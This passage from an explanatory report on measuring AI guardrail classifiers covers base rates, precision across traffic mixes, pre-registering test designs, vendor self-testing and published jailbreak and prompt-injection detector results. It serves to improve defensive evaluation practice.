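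| Hard benign share of traffic | Precision, 0.1% harmful | Precision, 0.5% harmful | Precision, 2% harmful | Lower threshold costs less above this harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 1.6% |

The last column comes from setting the expected costs of the two thresholds equal:

π* = extra FPR / (extra FPR + cost ratio × extra recall)

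"Extra" means the increase from lowering the threshold, and the cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the first row, the cost ratio is 20, the FPR rises by 1.64 points and recall rises by 9 points, so π* is 1.64 / (1.64 + 20 × 9), or 0.9%.

The team expects 0.5% of messages to be harmful, so the original threshold is better unless harmful messages are nearly twice as common as that. This margin is fairly narrow for a figure nobody has measured. If 1% of messages were harmful, the lower threshold would be better for a hard benign share below about 2.3%, and the original would be better above that. This uncertainty is another reason for the team to label a sample of its logs.

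Precision varies from 0.04 to 0.72 across the table, much more than the choice of threshold does, so a single precision figure would give the people planning the review team false confidence.

Teams should justify the range they choose. A team that has sampled its logs can use the confidence intervals for the shares. A team without logs should use a wide range, because a narrow one around a convenient guess will make almost any result look stable. It should also vary any other assumption that matters, such as the proportion of harmful messages that are attacks.

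### Fixing the design before the results

A team that chooses the mix after seeing the results can usually find one that favors its preferred guard, even without meaning to. Suppose two guards are equally good and a tester can pick among five independent test sets. The tester's favorite has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of leading on at least one. Five mixes drawn from the same items are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but picking among them still biases the result toward the favorite.

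Before running any guard on the final items, the team should therefore write down:

- the strata, the number of items in each and their sources
- the label rules, the reasons for excluding an item and the list of borderline items
- the rule for choosing the threshold
- the headline metric, the traffic weights and the ranges for the sensitivity report

The team can then freeze the file and record a checksum, as *PIDS-Bench* did for its splits. A checksum can show that the file hasn't changed since then, but the team could have run the guards before recording the checksum. An outside party should therefore hold a dated copy of the plan, or the team should post it publicly.

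Testers often learn things they couldn't have planned for. They can run a pilot on items that won't be in the final test and use it to fix unclear rules and estimate error rates. After the final run, they can still correct a mistake or try another analysis if they label it as a later addition and keep the planned result beside it. The International Network similarly advises evaluators who refine prompts or scoring rules as they go to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

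Yu and colleagues recommend both locking benchmarks for reproducibility and revising them as risks change. Version numbers make it possible to do both. A new version can add recent attacks, but scores from different versions aren't comparable until someone reruns the older guards on the new items. Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact wording of system prompts and scoring rules, since small changes can alter safety judgments. For guards that are language models, this includes the guard's instructions.

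### Vendors who test their own guards

Much of the published evidence about guards comes from companies that sell or promote them. These companies benefit from every testing choice that raises their scores, and readers rarely see the versions of a test that a company left unpublished, though the published results may still be accurate.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a model's result on a given benchmark. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

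Developers also documented less than outside parties did. When both had reported a result, developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce it, and outside parties filled in 16.6%. Those fields cover settings such as the prompt template, not the mix of items, and the study covers AI models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about guardrail tests. Different settings could also explain many of the disagreements.

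An independent tester is the obvious remedy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access an employee has, and METR will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic still chose its evaluators, and few guard vendors could arrange anything comparable.

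A small vendor has cheaper options. It can let a customer set the traffic weights and the penalty for a miss before the test, publish its guard's verdict on every public item so that others can rescore the results, or ask a rival to contribute a quarter of the hard benign items. If the guard does much worse on the rival's items, the gap is informative, but the rival also has an interest in the result, so the labels need an outside check.

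### What existing guidance covers

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on the draft and still links to the January version.

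The network advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to document the subject matter, difficulty and format of its items and the grading method. They should check whether the items cover the relevant tasks, are numerous enough to detect a difference, and are varied enough that shared quirks won't affect the result. They should also consider whether a model might have trained on the items.

This advice doesn't cover the share of items with each label, understandably, since it mainly concerns capability tests, which often have no harmless class, and excludes safeguard tests. A guard tester who followed it would still have to report the counts and outcomes for each stratum.

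*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, makes eight recommendations. The third, to construct a representative dataset for the task, is the most relevant to the mix. Guard testers can reweight their rates, so the items within each stratum have to be representative, but the proportions of the suite do not. The review also recommends acknowledging the limits of reused datasets, preparing for contamination and using statistical methods to compare models.

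Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a reporting framework that runs from design to publication. It covers validity, registering the design in advance, held-out data and contamination. They also propose tracing every score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, the single benchmark, a split of it, and the metric. For instance, a guard's "F1 on HarmBench" would become its F1 on plain requests in one category of one version of the set. This would prevent readers from comparing results that share only a name. Designers could treat each stratum of a suite as a split with its own counts.

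The framework's online tool automatically collects what organizations have already published, because earlier forms relied on people to fill them in. Reuel and colleagues count *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known template for describing datasets, among the checklists that take a lot of effort and duplicate work across teams. They say such documentation has not been widely adopted. In their comparison, *BetterBench*, a framework for assessing benchmark quality, partly covers both reporting and the description of benchmarks. By their measure, the median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

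NIST has drafted templates for documenting AI datasets and models, with comments due by September 16, 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

### Records in working software

Some guard software already stores part of this record with each score. One example is Mozilla's any-guardrail, a library for using and comparing guards. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing program. The software does not compare scores that differ in any of these, such as results from two editions of ToxicChat, or an F1 at the best possible threshold and an F1 at 0.5. It shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero.

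Each entry also records where the number came from and whether the guard was trained on the test data. The sample entry gives an F1 of 0.91 for a detector that the company deepset built to find planted instructions. It includes a warning, which many published tables would omit, that deepset trained the detector on the dataset used to test it.

The sample entry gives no item counts. Anyone with access to the dataset and split it names could count the harmful and harmless items, but those counts wouldn't give the guard's error rates. On a test with equal numbers of each, a guard would score an F1 of 0.91 if it caught every harmful item and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones, or if it caught 83% of the harmful items and flagged no harmless ones. Adding the four outcome counts to each entry would distinguish these cases and let users recompute the score for their own traffic.

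### Two objections to publishing the record

The first objection is that publishing the mix helps developers tune their guards to the test. This is a real risk if the headline score pools all the items. The example guard is equally accurate at its two thresholds, but if the suite had 1,000 ordinary benign items instead of 3,000, the guard would make 30 fewer errors at the lower threshold than at the higher one. With 5,000, it would make 30 more. A developer who knew the count could pick whichever threshold scored higher.

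Hiding the count is a poor solution because it also prevents readers from interpreting the score. If the testers report each stratum's rate and base the headline score on stated traffic weights, developers can no longer exploit the number of items in the suite. The traffic weights do affect the choice of threshold, but a buyer wants a guard tuned to realistic weights.

Testers can also publish a test's composition while keeping its items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images and text. A guard test could also use unseen items, with a public record of its composition and a few sample items from each stratum.

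The objection is partly right. If the record lists all seven disguises in the attack stratum, a developer can train the guard on those seven, and the measured recall will overstate how well it handles an eighth. To detect this, the testers can name five disguises and withhold the other two, stating only how many items use them. If the guard catches 90% of the items with named disguises and 50% of the rest, readers have good reason to suspect that the developer tuned it to the named ones, though the withheld disguises may also be harder to catch.

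The second objection is that full records take too much work for small teams. Yu and colleagues rate each item on their benchmark checklist as low, medium or high effort, and warn that uneven resources could widen existing inequalities between research groups. But the most useful part of the record takes little work. In the example, the flagged and passed counts for five kinds of test item are enough to recompute every score for the guard at that threshold, and the testing program already produces these ten numbers. Adding the sources, the label policy, the version and the threshold takes perhaps an hour.

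Double labeling is the slow part. At 25 items an hour, a second annotator would need 200 hours to label the whole suite. Labeling 100 random items from each stratum would take 20 hours and would still reveal a serious problem in any stratum. A team that doesn't have time even for that should say that one person labeled the items. Reuel and colleagues likewise don't require every field, because a partial record can still support comparisons.

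### Judging a score when the record is incomplete

Most readers will have only a partial record of a test suite's design. For example, Red Hat's September 2026 article *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* reports results for two guards against jailbreaks and prompt injection, one that matches fixed text patterns and one that is a DeBERTa classifier. It gives no item counts.

| | Pattern matcher | DeBERTa classifier |
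|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts passed | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Precision | 86.7% | 97.9% |

A reader can still learn a good deal from these figures by taking the following steps.

1. **Establish what the testers measured.** Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking this about any safety evaluation before asking which claims it supports. Here the testers measured the share of prompts, from several public datasets, that each guard classified correctly.

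2. **Recover the mix.** The formula for the harmful share given earlier, applied to the unrounded figures, yields 56.9% for both guards. If accuracy is missing, precision will do, because the odds that an item in the test is harmful equal precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / recall. That also gives 56.9% here. If the two methods disagreed by more than rounding allows, the reader should suspect an error or different items.

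3. **Compare the score with blocking everything and blocking nothing.** Red Hat calls the test roughly balanced and the pattern matcher only slightly better than a coin flip. But blocking every prompt would score 56.9%, so on accuracy the pattern matcher does worse than that. Its balanced accuracy is 56.6%, so it does have some ability to tell the two classes apart.

4. **Recompute the score for the traffic in question.** If 1% of prompts were harmful, precision would be about 27% for the classifier and 5% for the pattern matcher. The classifier is better on both recall and FPR, so changing only the harmful share can't reverse the ranking.

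5. **Try a less favorable set of harmless items.** The results don't separate ordinary prompts from lookalikes. The fine-tuned DeBERTa model in *PIDS-Bench* wrongly flagged 31.4% of harmless security prompts. If this classifier did the same and such prompts made up 5% of the harmless ones, its precision at a 1% harmful share would fall from 27% to 18%.

6. **Look for other missing facts that could change the conclusion.** The article doesn't state the classifier's threshold or whether its developer trained it on these datasets. Training overlap could explain part of its lead. Without the number of items, a reader can't calculate a margin of error either, so a gap of 1 point in specificity may be chance, while one of 66 points in recall almost certainly isn't.

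7. **Limit the conclusion to what is left.** These results are good evidence that the classifier catches more attacks like the ones in the test. They don't show how often it would interrupt a particular company's users. The company would have to measure that on its own logged messages.
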